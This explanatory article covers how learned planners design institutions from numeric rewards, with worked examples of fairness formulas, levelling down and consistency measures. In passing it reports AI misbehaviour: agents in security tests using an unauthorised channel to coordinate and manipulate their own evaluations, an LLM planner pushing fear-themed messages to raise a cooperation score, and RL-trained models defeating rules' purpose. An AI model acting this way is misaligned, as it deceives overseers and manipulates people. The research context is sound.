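# Numeric rewards for fairness and efficiency in machine-designed institutions, and how they mislead

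## What does it mean to give a machine-designed institution a numeric goal?

An institution is a set of rules that governs how people or software agents deal with one another. Examples include a tax schedule, a court procedure, and an agreement among four neighbours to share a common fund. People have mostly arrived at such rules through argument, precedent, and trial and error. In recent years, researchers have also used learning systems to search for them. A program tries many versions of the rules, usually in simulation, and keeps the ones whose results score highest.

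The planner is the program that chooses the rules. The participants are the people or agents who live under the rules and respond to them. The underlying goal is whatever the designers want from the institution, whether or not they can measure it, such as a fair division or a court that doesn't waste people's time. The planner can't learn from this goal directly because it needs a number after each trial. The proxy reward is the number that stands in for the goal.

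Most planners use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. The user must define a reward function that will encourage the behaviour they want, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.

### From mechanism design to learned planners

Economists have worked on the same problem for decades under the name of mechanism design. In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) calls it the "engineering" side of economic theory. The theorist starts from a social goal and asks whether some institution could attain it. The designer usually lacks the information to pick the right outcome directly. In Maskin's example, an energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Oil is the better choice in one state of the world and gas in the other, but only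 Alice and Bob know which state they are in. If the authority asks them, Alice always reports the state that favours gas, Bob always reports the one that favours oil, and the authority has to toss a coin. Maskin then builds a game with two moves for each player, in which self-interest leads to the right fuel in both states. Rules are incentive compatible when participants who pursue their own interests have no reason to hide or misrepresent what they know.

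Leonid Hurwicz introduced that idea, and the Nobel Prize organisation's 2007 press release credits him with starting the theory and Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson with developing it. In 2002 Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, proposed that a computer should work out a new mechanism for each situation. The designer enters the participants, their possible preferences, the probability of each, and an objective function, which is the numeric goal. The computer then looks for the best rules that nobody can manipulate. They also showed that this search is NP-complete (hard enough that computing time is expected to grow very quickly as cases get larger) even with two participants, unless the rules may include an element of chance.

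Learned planners don't need anyone to list all the preferences beforehand. In an early example, *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) had two simple learning programs play games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 4 and the other player earned none. Without a planner, the players learned to defect. A planner could add bonuses or fines, and its score was the sum of the players' original rewards. It began by rewarding cooperation. Once cooperation was common, fining the rare defector changed the players' rewards less than giving bonuses did, so the planner switched to fines, and cooperation continued. A game with two players and four possible outcomes leaves little room for the score to differ from the goal. Later planners had larger tasks, including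 setting tax schedules in a simulated economy and dividing a common fund among real players who voted on the result.

Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) reviewed this work in *Deep mechanism design* and placed it "largely at a proof-of-concept stage", adding that practitioners do not consider such mechanisms ready for real use. That is still roughly true, but interest in institutions for populations of AI agents grew in 2026. Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) opens with an incident from July of that year, in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal security tests found an unauthorised channel, began to coordinate, and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. Törnberg argues that aligning each model separately will not be enough. There is some evidence that enforced rules can change agents' behaviour when advice fails to. *A Society of Researchers*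 (2026) cites simulated markets in which an enforced governance structure cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while written principles in the agents' prompts brought no reliable improvement.

Much of this newer writing offers principles for human designers, but a smaller part uses machines to search for designs. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), for instance, one AI system arranges the instructions and feedback given to another, which writes strategies for a group. The arrangements differed qualitatively depending on which welfare formula the first system had to maximise.

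### The training loop

In one version of what economists call a public goods game, four people share a fund. Each round, one of them receives 10 coins and the other three receive 4 each. Everyone decides how many coins to pay in, the fund doubles, and a rule divides it among the four. A planner can be trained on this game.

1. The planner sets a rule for dividing the fund, such as equal shares, or shares in proportion to what each person paid in.
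2. The participants play under that rule for many rounds and adapt to it. Training with real people is rarely affordable, so these are usually simulated agents, sometimes virtual players: neural networks that imitate how people play.
3. A short program takes the results, for example each participant's final coins, and computes the proxy reward.
4. A learning algorithm adjusts the planner so that high-scoring rules become more likely, and the planner sets the next rule.

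The planner looks for the rule *r* that maximises *F*(*r*, *b*(*r*)), where *b*(*r*) is the participants' behaviour once they have adapted to *r*, and *F* turns the results into a number. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, identifies this nested structure as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits first and a follower responds.

A change of rule therefore affects the score both directly, by dividing the coins differently, and indirectly, by changing how members behave. Suppose everyone pays in everything, so that 22 coins become 44. Proportional shares give the richer member 20 and the others 8 each, while equal shares give everybody 11. If behaviour stayed the same, equal shares would raise the poorest from 8 to 11 without lowering the total. But members pay in less under equal shares, because each coin they pay in brings them back only half a coin.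 A planner that ignores this change in behaviour will overrate equal shares. In the games of Baumann and colleagues, the planner's score left out its own bonuses and fines, so it could rise only if the players learned to act differently.

The loop is also unstable if planner and participants learn at the same speed, because the planner keeps tuning its rules to behaviour that the participants have already given up. Tacchetti and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to let participants adapt quickly in an inner loop while the planner changes slowly in an outer one, over many batches of fresh participants. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes another from work on taxes, in which simulated workers learned to live with random tax rates before the planner began to choose them. Neither remedy helps once training is over and the rule is frozen, because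 real participants keep adapting. As *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out, incentive structures erode this way, and institutions then have to update or stop working.

### Why one number, and why in advance

The fourth step requires a single number because the learning algorithm has to determine whether the last change was an improvement. With two numbers, such as the total coins and the coins of the poorest member, one can rise while the other falls. The algorithm then has no way to determine whether the change was an improvement until someone specifies how much a gain in one counts against a loss in the other.

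Many researchers think little is lost by reducing a goal to a number. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, tried to specify exactly which goals this is true of, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, discuss the implications. A goal can be expressed as a reward only if the preferences behind it obey five axioms. One of them, completeness, requires the designer to prefer one of any two possible outcomes or be indifferent between them. A designer who believes that justice and happiness cannot be measured against each other therefore cannot express that belief as a reward.

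*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues against relying on a single reward and points to methods that keep several objectives separate. Rawat describes such a method for policy design, in which the developers of a climate model trained one policy for each of a hundred weightings of temperature against economic output, then kept those that no other policy beat on both counts. This is an improvement because people can see the results before they choose a policy. But they still have to choose, and each policy was still trained on a single number.

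The designer must choose the reward before the search begins, because the reward guides the search from the first update. The designer cannot test it against the planner's eventual proposals, because the search is meant to find them and the networks can explore what Tacchetti and colleagues call "an almost unbounded set of policies". The designer can revise the reward after seeing the result and search again, but must also choose the new reward before seeing what it will produce.

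Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, show how this plays out. They placed six language-model agents in two teams on a small grid, where the agents gathered materials for two building projects. Every ten turns the simulation removed the agent that had contributed least. An evolutionary search then rewrote the agents' shared rules to raise a score:

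*S* = max(0, 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict)

The best rules scored 0.556, compared with 0.332 for rules that a strong language model drafted in a single attempt and 0.249 for a "helpful, harmless, honest" rulebook. Agents under the best rules almost stopped talking. Communication and other social actions made up 0.9% of their actions, compared with 62.2% under the helpful rulebook. The score has no term that rewards or penalizes conversation. The silence was probably harmless in this game, but optimizing for the same formula would have removed conversation just as thoroughly from an institution where talk has a value of its own.

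Kumar and colleagues included the survival term to protect the worst-off. But the simulation removed four of the six agents whatever the rules were, so survival added the same 0.1 to all three of those scores, and the search was in effect optimizing for productivity. The team also tested 27 combinations of weights, and the evolved rules beat the helpful rulebook in every one. This is reassuring about the weights, but it does not test the choice of measures, which was the same in all 27.

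### Where meaning gets lost

Back to the fund, and suppose the four members want a fair division that leaves everyone better off. The designer settles on two measures, the total coins after the round and the coins of the poorest member, and adds them up with a weight *w*:

score = total + *w* × poorest

| Rule and behaviour | Final coins | Total | Poorest | Score, *w* = 0.5 | Score, *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
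| Proportional shares, all pay in everything | 20, 8, 8, 8 | 44 | 8 | 48 | 60 |
| Equal shares, richer member pays in 8, others everything | 12, 10, 10, 10 | 42 | 10 | 47 | 62 |
| Equal shares, richer member pays in nothing, others everything | 16, 6, 6, 6 | 34 | 6 | 37 | 46 |
| Equal shares, nobody pays in | 10, 4, 4, 4 | 22 | 4 | 24 | 30 |

Some of the meaning is lost when the designer chooses what to measure. Both measures use only the final number of coins each member has, so they cannot distinguish a member who paid in everything from one who paid in nothing and ended up with the same amount. If the four members think fairness depends partly on effort, the choice of measures excludes their idea of fairness before anything is calculated.

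Combining the measures into one number also requires choosing *w*, which the phrase "a fair division" does not specify. With *w* at 0.5, proportional shares beat the second row's version of equal shares by 48 to 47. With *w* at 2, they lose by 60 to 62, and with *w* at 1, the two tie.

The simulated participants can also mislead the planner. The second row predicts that the richer member will pay in 8 coins out of 10. If the real member pays in nothing, equal shares lose at every weight. The pessimistic rows are plausible, since Tacchetti and colleagues report that real players under equal division rapidly learn to contribute little or nothing, and the fund tends to collapse. A planner trained on generous simulated players would give equal shares an excellent score and recommend them. Better imitations of people would help, but the reviewers point out that a good imitation needs data on how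 people behave under the new rule, and the new rule does not exist until a planner has trained on the imitation.

### Two kinds of failure

Garrido-Merchán treats writing a reward as mechanism design with a single participant. The designer writes a payoff rule, and the learner adopts whatever behaviour earns the most reward. On this view, reward hacking, in which a learner collects its reward without doing what the designer wanted, is a failure of incentive compatibility. A machine-designed institution has two levels at which this can happen. The designer sets a reward for the planner, and the planner sets rules for the participants.

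Proxy exploitation is a failure in which the planner raises its reward in ways that do not serve the underlying goal. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) describes a language-model planner told to maximise cooperation in a simulated network. The planner readily chose intense, fear-themed messages, sent in bursts to the best-connected members, because these messages worked. The participants did nothing dishonest, but the score measured only their cooperation and not how the planner obtained it.

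Participants game an institution when they change their behaviour to profit from how its rules are written. Simulated workers under a learned tax schedule, for example, moved income from one tax year to another. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that language models trained by reinforcement learning inside simulated rule systems learned to comply with rules formally while defeating their purpose.

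Proxy exploitation and gaming need different remedies. The designer has to repair the score to stop proxy exploitation, but in cases of gaming the score may be sound and the rule at fault. Classical mechanism design offers proofs that participants cannot gain by manipulating certain rules. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that neither a learned mechanism nor the process of learning it comes with such a guarantee.

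The two failures can also reinforce each other. Suppose the planner divides the fund according to the share of their own coins that people pay in, and relies on them to declare how many they have. The richer member declares 4 coins instead of 10, pays in all 4, and counts as having given everything. The fund grows from 16 to 32 and everyone receives 8. The richer member actually ends up with 14 coins, compared with 11 if they had been honest. If the designer computes the planner's reward from the same declarations, all four people appear to have exactly 8 coins, so a planner rewarded for equality receives the maximum reward for a rule that makes lying profitable.

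## How is fairness in who gets what turned into one number?

The score for the four-member fund was the total coins plus a weighted amount for the poorest member. This is one of many formulas that combine everyone's outcomes into one number for ranking states of a society. Economists call any such formula a social welfare function. The choice of formula matters only when there are several participants, because with just one, as Garrido-Merchán points out, the sum of all payoffs equals the smallest payoff.

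Designers build these rewards in two ways, according to *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025). Some put fairness inside the welfare function, for instance by making a poor participant's coins count for more. Others measure inequality separately and combine the result with the total.

Three outcomes of the fund show how the formulas differ. Under proportional shares, the members end with 20, 8, 8 and 8 coins. Under equal shares, they end with 12, 10, 10 and 10 if the richer member holds back only two coins. If nobody pays in, they keep 10, 4, 4 and 4. In the formulas, *x*ᵢ is the number of coins member *i* has, and Σ is the sum over all members.

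### The total and the minimum

The utilitarian sum is the simplest formula:

*W* = Σ *x*ᵢ

The sum counts each coin the same whoever gets it, so proportional shares score higher, 44 to 42. But an outcome of 44, 0, 0 and 0 would also score 44. Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a system trained to maximize a total like this may sacrifice some users to do so.

Maximin looks only at the worst-off member:

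*W* = the smallest *x*ᵢ

The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the people at the bottom. Equal shares now win by 10 to 8. But maximin ignores everything above the bottom. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field, notes that it tolerates inequality in the top half of a distribution. It can also sacrifice large gains for most people. In Weng's example, it ranks a society where everyone has 1 above one where one person has 0 and everybody else has 100.

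The survey describes a compromise in which the planner maximises the welfare of the worst-off participant until doing so reduces total welfare unacceptably, and then switches some participants to the utilitarian goal of maximising the total. Somebody still has to decide how much loss is unacceptable, but officials can at least discuss that limit in practical terms.

### Counting in percentages

The Nash product multiplies everyone's coins:

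*W* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × *x*₃ × …

Researchers often use the geometric mean or the sum of the logarithms instead, and both rank outcomes in the same order as the product. The score depends on the percentage by which each person gains or loses. If a planner takes half of a rich member's coins, it must at least double a poor member's coins to keep the score from falling. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) presents this as a balance between fairness and efficiency, since transfers to the poor raise the product unless they waste too much. In the fund, equal shares score higher, by 12,000 to 10,240.

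If one member has nothing, the product is zero no matter what the others have, and negative incomes make it meaningless. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), which compares ways of training agents to cooperate, avoids this by using an offset of 5. But adding an offset to every income can change which distribution scores higher. Without one, two people with 9 coins each score 81, while a pair with 1 and 60 coins scores 60. With an offset of 5, the equal pair scores 196 and the unequal pair scores 390.

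In the same experiments, the Nash product worked well in one game and badly in another. In Clean Up, where agents harvest apples and somebody has to keep a river clean, the most productive agents collected 1,405 apples and had a Nash welfare of 65. The agents with the highest Nash welfare collected 1,353 apples and scored 270, so a much more even division reduced the harvest by less than 4%. But in Commons Harvest, the settings with the highest Nash welfare made the agents equal by cutting their output to the level of a standard learning algorithm. The paper calls this the metric's failure mode.

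The alpha-fair family joins all three formulas together with a single parameter, α:

*W* = Σ *x*ᵢ^(1−α) ÷ (1−α), or Σ log *x*ᵢ when α = 1

The parameter α sets how much more a coin counts when it goes to someone poorer. If one member has half as much as another, an extra coin for the poorer one counts 2^α times as much. At α = 0 it counts the same, which gives the utilitarian sum. At α = 1 it counts double, which gives the Nash product. As α grows without limit, the formula approaches maximin. In the fund, the highest-scoring option changes from proportional to equal shares when α is just above 0.5. *FairDICE* (2025) uses this family of formulas as the objective for training policies on recorded data.

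There is a good argument for choosing from this family. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, start from four requirements:

- If everyone is better off, the score must rise.
- It must not matter which person has which income.
- People whose incomes stay the same must not affect a comparison.
- Multiplying all incomes by the same number must not change the ranking.

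Debreu and Gorman proved that every continuous formula that meets all four conditions belongs to one family with a single parameter, α. Heidari and colleagues interpret α as an attitude to risk. They imagine someone who must choose between societies without knowing which member they will be. The more this person fears ending up poor, the higher α is.

The four requirements narrow the choice to one parameter, α, but they don't fix its value, and the operational research survey says α is hard to interpret in practice. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) is therefore only partly right that building on this theory avoids arbitrary or ad hoc criteria of fairness. A different set of axioms, which Kaneko and Nakamura published in 1979, does single out the Nash product, but a designer who wants another α can reject one of those axioms.

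The Atkinson index uses the same mathematics to measure inequality alone. At its middle setting, which corresponds to α = 1, it is

*A* = 1 − (geometric mean ÷ ordinary mean)

Under proportional shares the ordinary mean is 11 coins and the geometric mean is 10.06, so *A* is 0.086. UN DESA, the United Nations department for economic and social affairs, explains the index as the percentage of total income that a society would have to forgo to make shares more equal. A group with this attitude to inequality would give up 8.6% of its coins to divide the rest evenly. The index is also 0.086 when nobody pays in, because the shares of 10, 4, 4 and 4 are exactly half of 20, 8, 8 and 8, and dividing by the mean removes all information about how much there was to share.

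### Comparing people with each other

The Gini coefficient, the most widely used measure of inequality, adds up the gaps between people:

Gini = (sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all *i* and *j*) ÷ (2 × *N* × total income)

*N* is the number of people, and the sum counts each pair twice. Under proportional shares, three pairs have a gap of 12 coins, so the sum is 2 × 3 × 12 = 72. Dividing by 2 × 4 × 44 gives a Gini of 0.205. Equal shares have a Gini of 0.036. But the fund that nobody pays into also has a Gini of 0.205, for the same reason as before.

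UN DESA adds that very different distributions can have the same Gini. Incomes of 10, 10, 10 and 70 have a Gini of 0.45, and so do incomes of 0, 20, 20 and 60, where one person has nothing. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) concludes more generally that minimising inequality is not the same as maximising fairness, because minimising inequality gives no particular priority to the less advantaged.

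The generalised Gini welfare function does give them priority. It lines people up from poorest to richest and gives each place in the line a weight:

*W* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … , with *w*₁ > *w*₂ > …

Here *x*₁ is the lowest income. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, equal shares score 10.2 and proportional shares score 9.2. If all weights but the first shrink towards zero, the formula becomes maximin, and if all the weights are equal, it becomes the sum. Its weakness is that a person's weight depends only on their income rank, not on the gaps between incomes. The richest member's next coin adds the same amount to the score whether that member is one coin ahead of the others or a thousand.

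Weng applied this formula to deep reinforcement learning in a small trial on traffic lights. The program controlled a simulated junction with eight lanes, and each lane counted as a participant. A standard learner that minimised the overall wait produced an average wait of 420.72 time steps. A learner trained on the generalised Gini averaged 427.05, only about 1.5% longer, and spread the waiting much more evenly across the lanes. The trial covered a single junction, and Weng presented the result as preliminary.

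The formula is still in use. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single network to produce fair policies for many sets of preferences, so that users can choose among them later. They found that policies can be fairer if they keep track of what each user has received so far and make up for earlier shortfalls. Policies that sometimes choose at random can also be fairer than those that never do.

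When outcomes are random, the formulas leave open whether to average before or after computing the score. For example, a planner might toss a coin each round between two players, giving the winner 10 coins and the loser none. Each player gets 5 coins on average. With weights of 0.7 for the poorer player and 0.3 for the richer, those averages score 5, but scoring each round first gives an average of only 3. A planner that always gives both players 4 coins scores 4 either way, so the order of averaging determines which planner scores higher.

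*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that designers must average each person's returns across runs before calculating welfare, because only the welfare of expected returns guarantees fair treatment. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* instead scores welfare from the actual outcomes of each complete run. Averaging first seems reasonable if a coin toss is repeated every day and luck evens out. But people live under a tax schedule only once, and someone who ends up poor gains nothing from having done well in other simulated runs.

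### Three tests

Three simple tests help to sort these measures.

1. **Transfer.** Moving coins from a richer person to a poorer one should not lower the score, provided the amount is smaller than the gap between them. Economists call this the Pigou-Dalton principle.
2. **Free gain.** If one person gains and nobody loses, the score should not fall.
3. **Doubling.** If everyone's income doubles, a measure of inequality should stay the same.

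The third test applies only to inequality indices. In the table, a planner trained on an index receives 1 minus the index, so a higher score means less inequality.

| Score | Transfer | Free gain | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Passes (no change) | Passes | Does not apply |
| Maximin | Passes (rises or no change) | Passes (rises or no change) | Does not apply |
| Nash product and alpha-fair with α above 0, positive incomes | Passes | Passes | Does not apply |
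| Generalised Gini, all weights positive | Passes | Passes | Does not apply |
| 1 − Gini | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 1 − Atkinson | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Weng and Siddique et al. use stricter versions of the first two tests, which require the score to rise. Under these versions, the utilitarian sum fails the transfer test and maximin fails both.

The failures in the free-gain column are serious for a planner. When four people have 10 coins each, 1 − Gini is at its maximum of 1. If one of them finds an extra coin, the score falls, so a planner trained on it scores higher by preventing the find. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a common fix, which is to use the mean income minus the mean times the Gini.

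The doubling test is controversial. The philosopher Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, compares a society where some people are at level 2,000 and others at 1,000 with one where they are at 20 and 10. The Gini is the same in both, but Temkin finds it hard to deny that inequality is worse in the richer society, where the gap is 1,000 instead of 10. The variance, another common measure, is higher in the richer society, but it also rises when the same incomes are counted in cents instead of dollars.

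### What "equality times productivity" rewards

The best-known planner of this kind sets income taxes for simulated workers who gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, trained it on two different rewards, one of which multiplies equality by productivity:

equality = 1 − (*N* ÷ (*N* − 1)) × Gini

productivity = total income

The Gini of a small group can't reach 1. With four people, its maximum is 0.75. Multiplying the Gini by *N* ÷ (*N* − 1) raises that maximum to 1, so that equality runs from 0 to 1. Zheng and colleagues describe the product of equality and productivity as a balance between the two.

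Rank the people from poorest (*i* = 1) to richest (*i* = *N*). Person *i* is richer than *i* − 1 people and poorer than *N* − *i*. When the Gini formula adds up the gaps, it therefore adds this person's income *i* − 1 times and subtracts it *N* − *i* times, a net count of 2*i* − *N* − 1. The formula counts every pair twice, which cancels the 2 below the line, so

Gini × total = Σ (2*i* − *N* − 1)*x*ᵢ ÷ *N*

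Multiplying equality by productivity gives the total minus *N* ÷ (*N* − 1) times this amount:

equality × productivity = Σ *x*ᵢ − Σ (2*i* − *N* − 1)*x*ᵢ ÷ (*N* − 1)

Collecting the terms for each person leaves

equality × productivity = Σ [2(*N* − *i*) ÷ (*N* − 1)] × *x*ᵢ

The product is thus a weighted sum of incomes, with weights that fall in equal steps from 2 for the poorest person to zero for the richest.

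With four people, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. Incomes of 10, 10, 10 and 70 score 20 + 13.3 + 6.7 + 0 = 40. Incomes of 10, 10, 10 and 10 also score 40, although the total is 60 coins lower. So do incomes of 0, 20, 20 and 60. With two people, the weights are 2 and 0, so the score is twice the poorer person's income and the "balance" becomes maximin.

The product passes the transfer test, but it passes the free-gain test only because that test counts no change as a pass. It is very close to a generalised Gini welfare function. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires only that no weight is negative and that weights never increase with income, and the product meets that definition once it is divided by *N*. Siddique and colleagues require every weight to be positive, and the product falls short because the highest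 earner's weight is zero.

The stretching factor causes the zero. Without it, the mean multiplied by (1 − Gini) gives four people weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, from poorest to richest. The society with the 70-coin member would then score 13.75 and the society of equals 10, so the extra 60 coins count only if this seemingly minor correction is left out.

The richest person's income has a weight of zero, so it raises the score only when some of it reaches the others through tax and trade. In the simulated economy, the government divides tax revenue equally among everyone. Taking a coin in tax from the richest of four people does not lower the score, and sharing it out adds 1, the average of the four weights. A coin from the second-richest adds a net 1/3, while taxing either of the two poorest lowers the score. As long as nobody changes their behaviour, then, taxing people in the top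 half of the population raises the score.

The product also leaves out effort, because it contains only coins. In the simulation, moving, gathering, trading and building all take labour, and each worker's own reward subtracts that labour from the benefit of having coins. If everyone had to work twice as long for the same income, the workers would be worse off, but the planner's score would stay the same. The other reward that Zheng and colleagues used does count effort, because it averages the workers' own rewards, giving more weight to those on low incomes.

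### Levelling down

The free-gain test matters because of an old philosophical objection. In *Equality or Priority?*, a 1991 lecture, Derek Parfit considers people who believe that inequality is bad in itself. If they are right, the disappearance of inequality must be an improvement in one way, however it happens. That would hold even if a natural disaster took away the extra resources of the better-off and helped nobody, or if someone blinded the sighted in a society where half the people were already blind, without helping the blind. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection and says that many people find the implication "quite absurd".

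A planner rewarded for equality alone would act on this implication. The free-gain test is the same objection in reverse, because a score that falls when somebody gains without anyone else losing must rise when that person loses the gain, even though nobody benefits. So 1 − Gini and 1 − Atkinson, which fail the test, can reward levelling down, while a score that passes cannot. Equality times productivity is a borderline case because it gives the planner no reason either to destroy the richest person's surplus income or to protect it.

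Few egalitarians care only about equality, and they usually reply that it is one value among several. Parfit illustrates this pluralist position with three outcomes: everyone is at 150, half are at 199 and half at 200, or half are at 101 and half at 200. Someone who cares only about equality ranks universal 150 first, and a utilitarian ranks it last. Most pluralists rank it second. They prefer the 199 society to it because that society is much richer and only slightly less equal, but they rank the 101 society below it because that one is only slightly richer and much less equal.

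Multiplying equality by productivity gives the pluralists' ranking. For four people, the 199 society scores 797, universal 150 scores 600, and the 101 society scores 470. Parfit then asks how low the poorer half could fall, with the other half at 200, before universal 150 became the better outcome. He thinks pluralists have no principled way to answer, and that anything between 120 and 150 may be a hard case. The formula gives an exact answer, but it depends on the size of the group. The threshold is 150 for two people, 140 for four, and about 133 for a large population. Anyone who uses the formula therefore accepts more inequality in bigger groups without having decided to, and it is hard to think of a moral reason for this.

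The pluralist reply doesn't fully satisfy Parfit. Pluralists can agree that levelling down is wrong overall, but they still have to say that there is something good about it, which the objection denies. Parfit (2012) later insisted that a moral theory can be implausible in what it counts as a reason, even if its verdicts are acceptable. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) also finds the standard pluralist reply inadequate, but as an answer to a different charge, that egalitarians must sometimes think they ought to level down.

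Temkin accepts the implication and defends it. He traces the objection to a principle he calls the Slogan, which holds that one situation cannot be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. He thinks the Slogan is false. A world where the wicked flourish more than the good may be worse for nobody, yet most people would find something wrong with it. If an outcome can be bad without being bad for anyone, unfair inequality could be one thing that makes it bad. Temkin would not blind anybody, because he thinks equality matters but other values clearly outweigh it in that case.

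Who is right matters much less to the designer of a reward. A planner responds only to the final score, so it makes no difference whether levelling down is good in one respect, provided that it never raises that score. Valuing income as well as equality does not guarantee this. Suppose the score is total income minus 200 times the Gini coefficient. Incomes of 10, 10, 10 and 70 score 100 − 90 = 10, while four incomes of 10 score 40. The planner would be rewarded for destroying 60 coins, even though the score counts income as well as equality.

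Instead of equality, Parfit proposes giving priority to people who are badly off, without comparing them with others. The alpha-fair formulas fit this view well, because each person's contribution to the score depends only on their own income. The generalised Gini fits the egalitarian view better, because a person's weight depends on who is above and below them. Temkin objects that priority permits huge increases in inequality in exchange for slight gains at the bottom, as maximin does.

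Machine learning researchers have encountered levelling down in practice. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, examined methods that make a system treat demographic groups alike, usually by closing the gap between them in some rate, such as how often the system approves their applications. Often the quickest way to close the gap is to make the system worse for the group it served better. They call the result "strict egalitarianism by default", because the field mostly arrived at it by choosing what was easy to measure, and seldom through a considered view of justice.

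In their tests, two popular software toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, raised rates for the disadvantaged group and lowered them for the advantaged one. This alone doesn't prove levelling down, since the loss to one group may have been necessary for the gain to the other. The usual reports couldn't show whether it had happened, because they give only a single number for the gap between the groups. That number doesn't show who lost, and a gap of zero can mean that both groups do well or that both do badly.

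Equal shares of a common fund can leave everyone badly off, as they did in a simulation in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026).

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the gap with a floor. The designer sets a minimum rate for every group, and the system must improve its results for any group below it. Making the better-off group worse off does nothing to meet the requirement. A floor puts no limit on inequality above it. That is acceptable to someone who thinks justice means that everyone has enough, but it leaves out what Temkin wanted to keep.

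## How are consistency and procedural economy turned into numbers?

Welfare functions suit institutions that distribute coins, but courts, benefit offices and the moderation teams of online platforms mostly make decisions. People also expect these institutions to give the same answer to the same claim, and to give it without long delays. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) lists both among the demands on a legal system. Legal certainty requires predictable and consistent outcomes, and procedural economy means putting the rule of law into practice cost-effectively. A planner that writes rules for deciding cases needs a numerical measure of each.

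### Similar people, similar chances

The best-known formula for consistency comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links it to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency. The formula is

D(*Mx*, *My*) ≤ d(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* and *y* are two people, and *M* is the decision rule, which gives each of them a probability for every possible outcome. On the right, *d* is how much the two people differ for the purpose of this decision, from 0 to 1, and *D* on the left is how much their probabilities differ. For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest *D* is the gap between their chances of a yes. If two applicants for a disability benefit differ by 0.1, the office may approve them with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, but not 0.9 and 0.6.

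Dwork and colleagues treat this as a hard limit and let the decision-maker pursue any goal within it. In a reward, it would more likely become a penalty, such as the average amount by which D exceeds d. The planner could then accept some inconsistency in exchange for savings elsewhere. The planner also couldn't check every pair, because 10,000 files make about 50 million pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that no method based on sampling can guarantee that the rule holds for every pair.

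The larger difficulty is that somebody has to supply the distance measure, d. Dwork and colleagues call this one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to provide the measure, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. It often can't be calculated from the files alone. Say two applicants missed a medical examination, one because she was in hospital and the other because he forgot. If their files are otherwise identical and don't record the reasons, the distance calculated from them is zero, and the formula requires the office to treat both applicants alike.

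In law, similarity also depends on reasons. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) illustrates this with a bylaw that bans vehicles from a park, drawing on the philosopher John Horty's work. Suppose a court has ruled that a moped is a vehicle because its speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. A motorised scooter is then a vehicle for the same reason, and a child's tricycle is not. An ambulance raises a reason no court has weighed yet, so the next court may decide either way. A distance measure based on engines and speed would put the ambulance right next to the moped.

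### The same file, different deciders

Giving the same file to several deciders avoids having to choose d. If six out of ten officers approve an application and four refuse it, 24 of the 45 possible pairs of officers disagree, or 53%. For prison terms or fines, the standard deviation measures the disagreement. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company that ran such a test on its underwriters. The typical gap between two quotes for the same customer was 55% of their average, while executives had expected about 10%.

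Courts can rarely compare how different judges decide the same case, since each case normally goes to one judge or panel. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compares judges indirectly by fitting simple models to each judge's past decisions and then testing them on other judges' cases. Models that explained judge 16's decisions did not explain those of judges 1 and 8. Some of that gap could come from differences between the cases, which a test on identical files would rule out.

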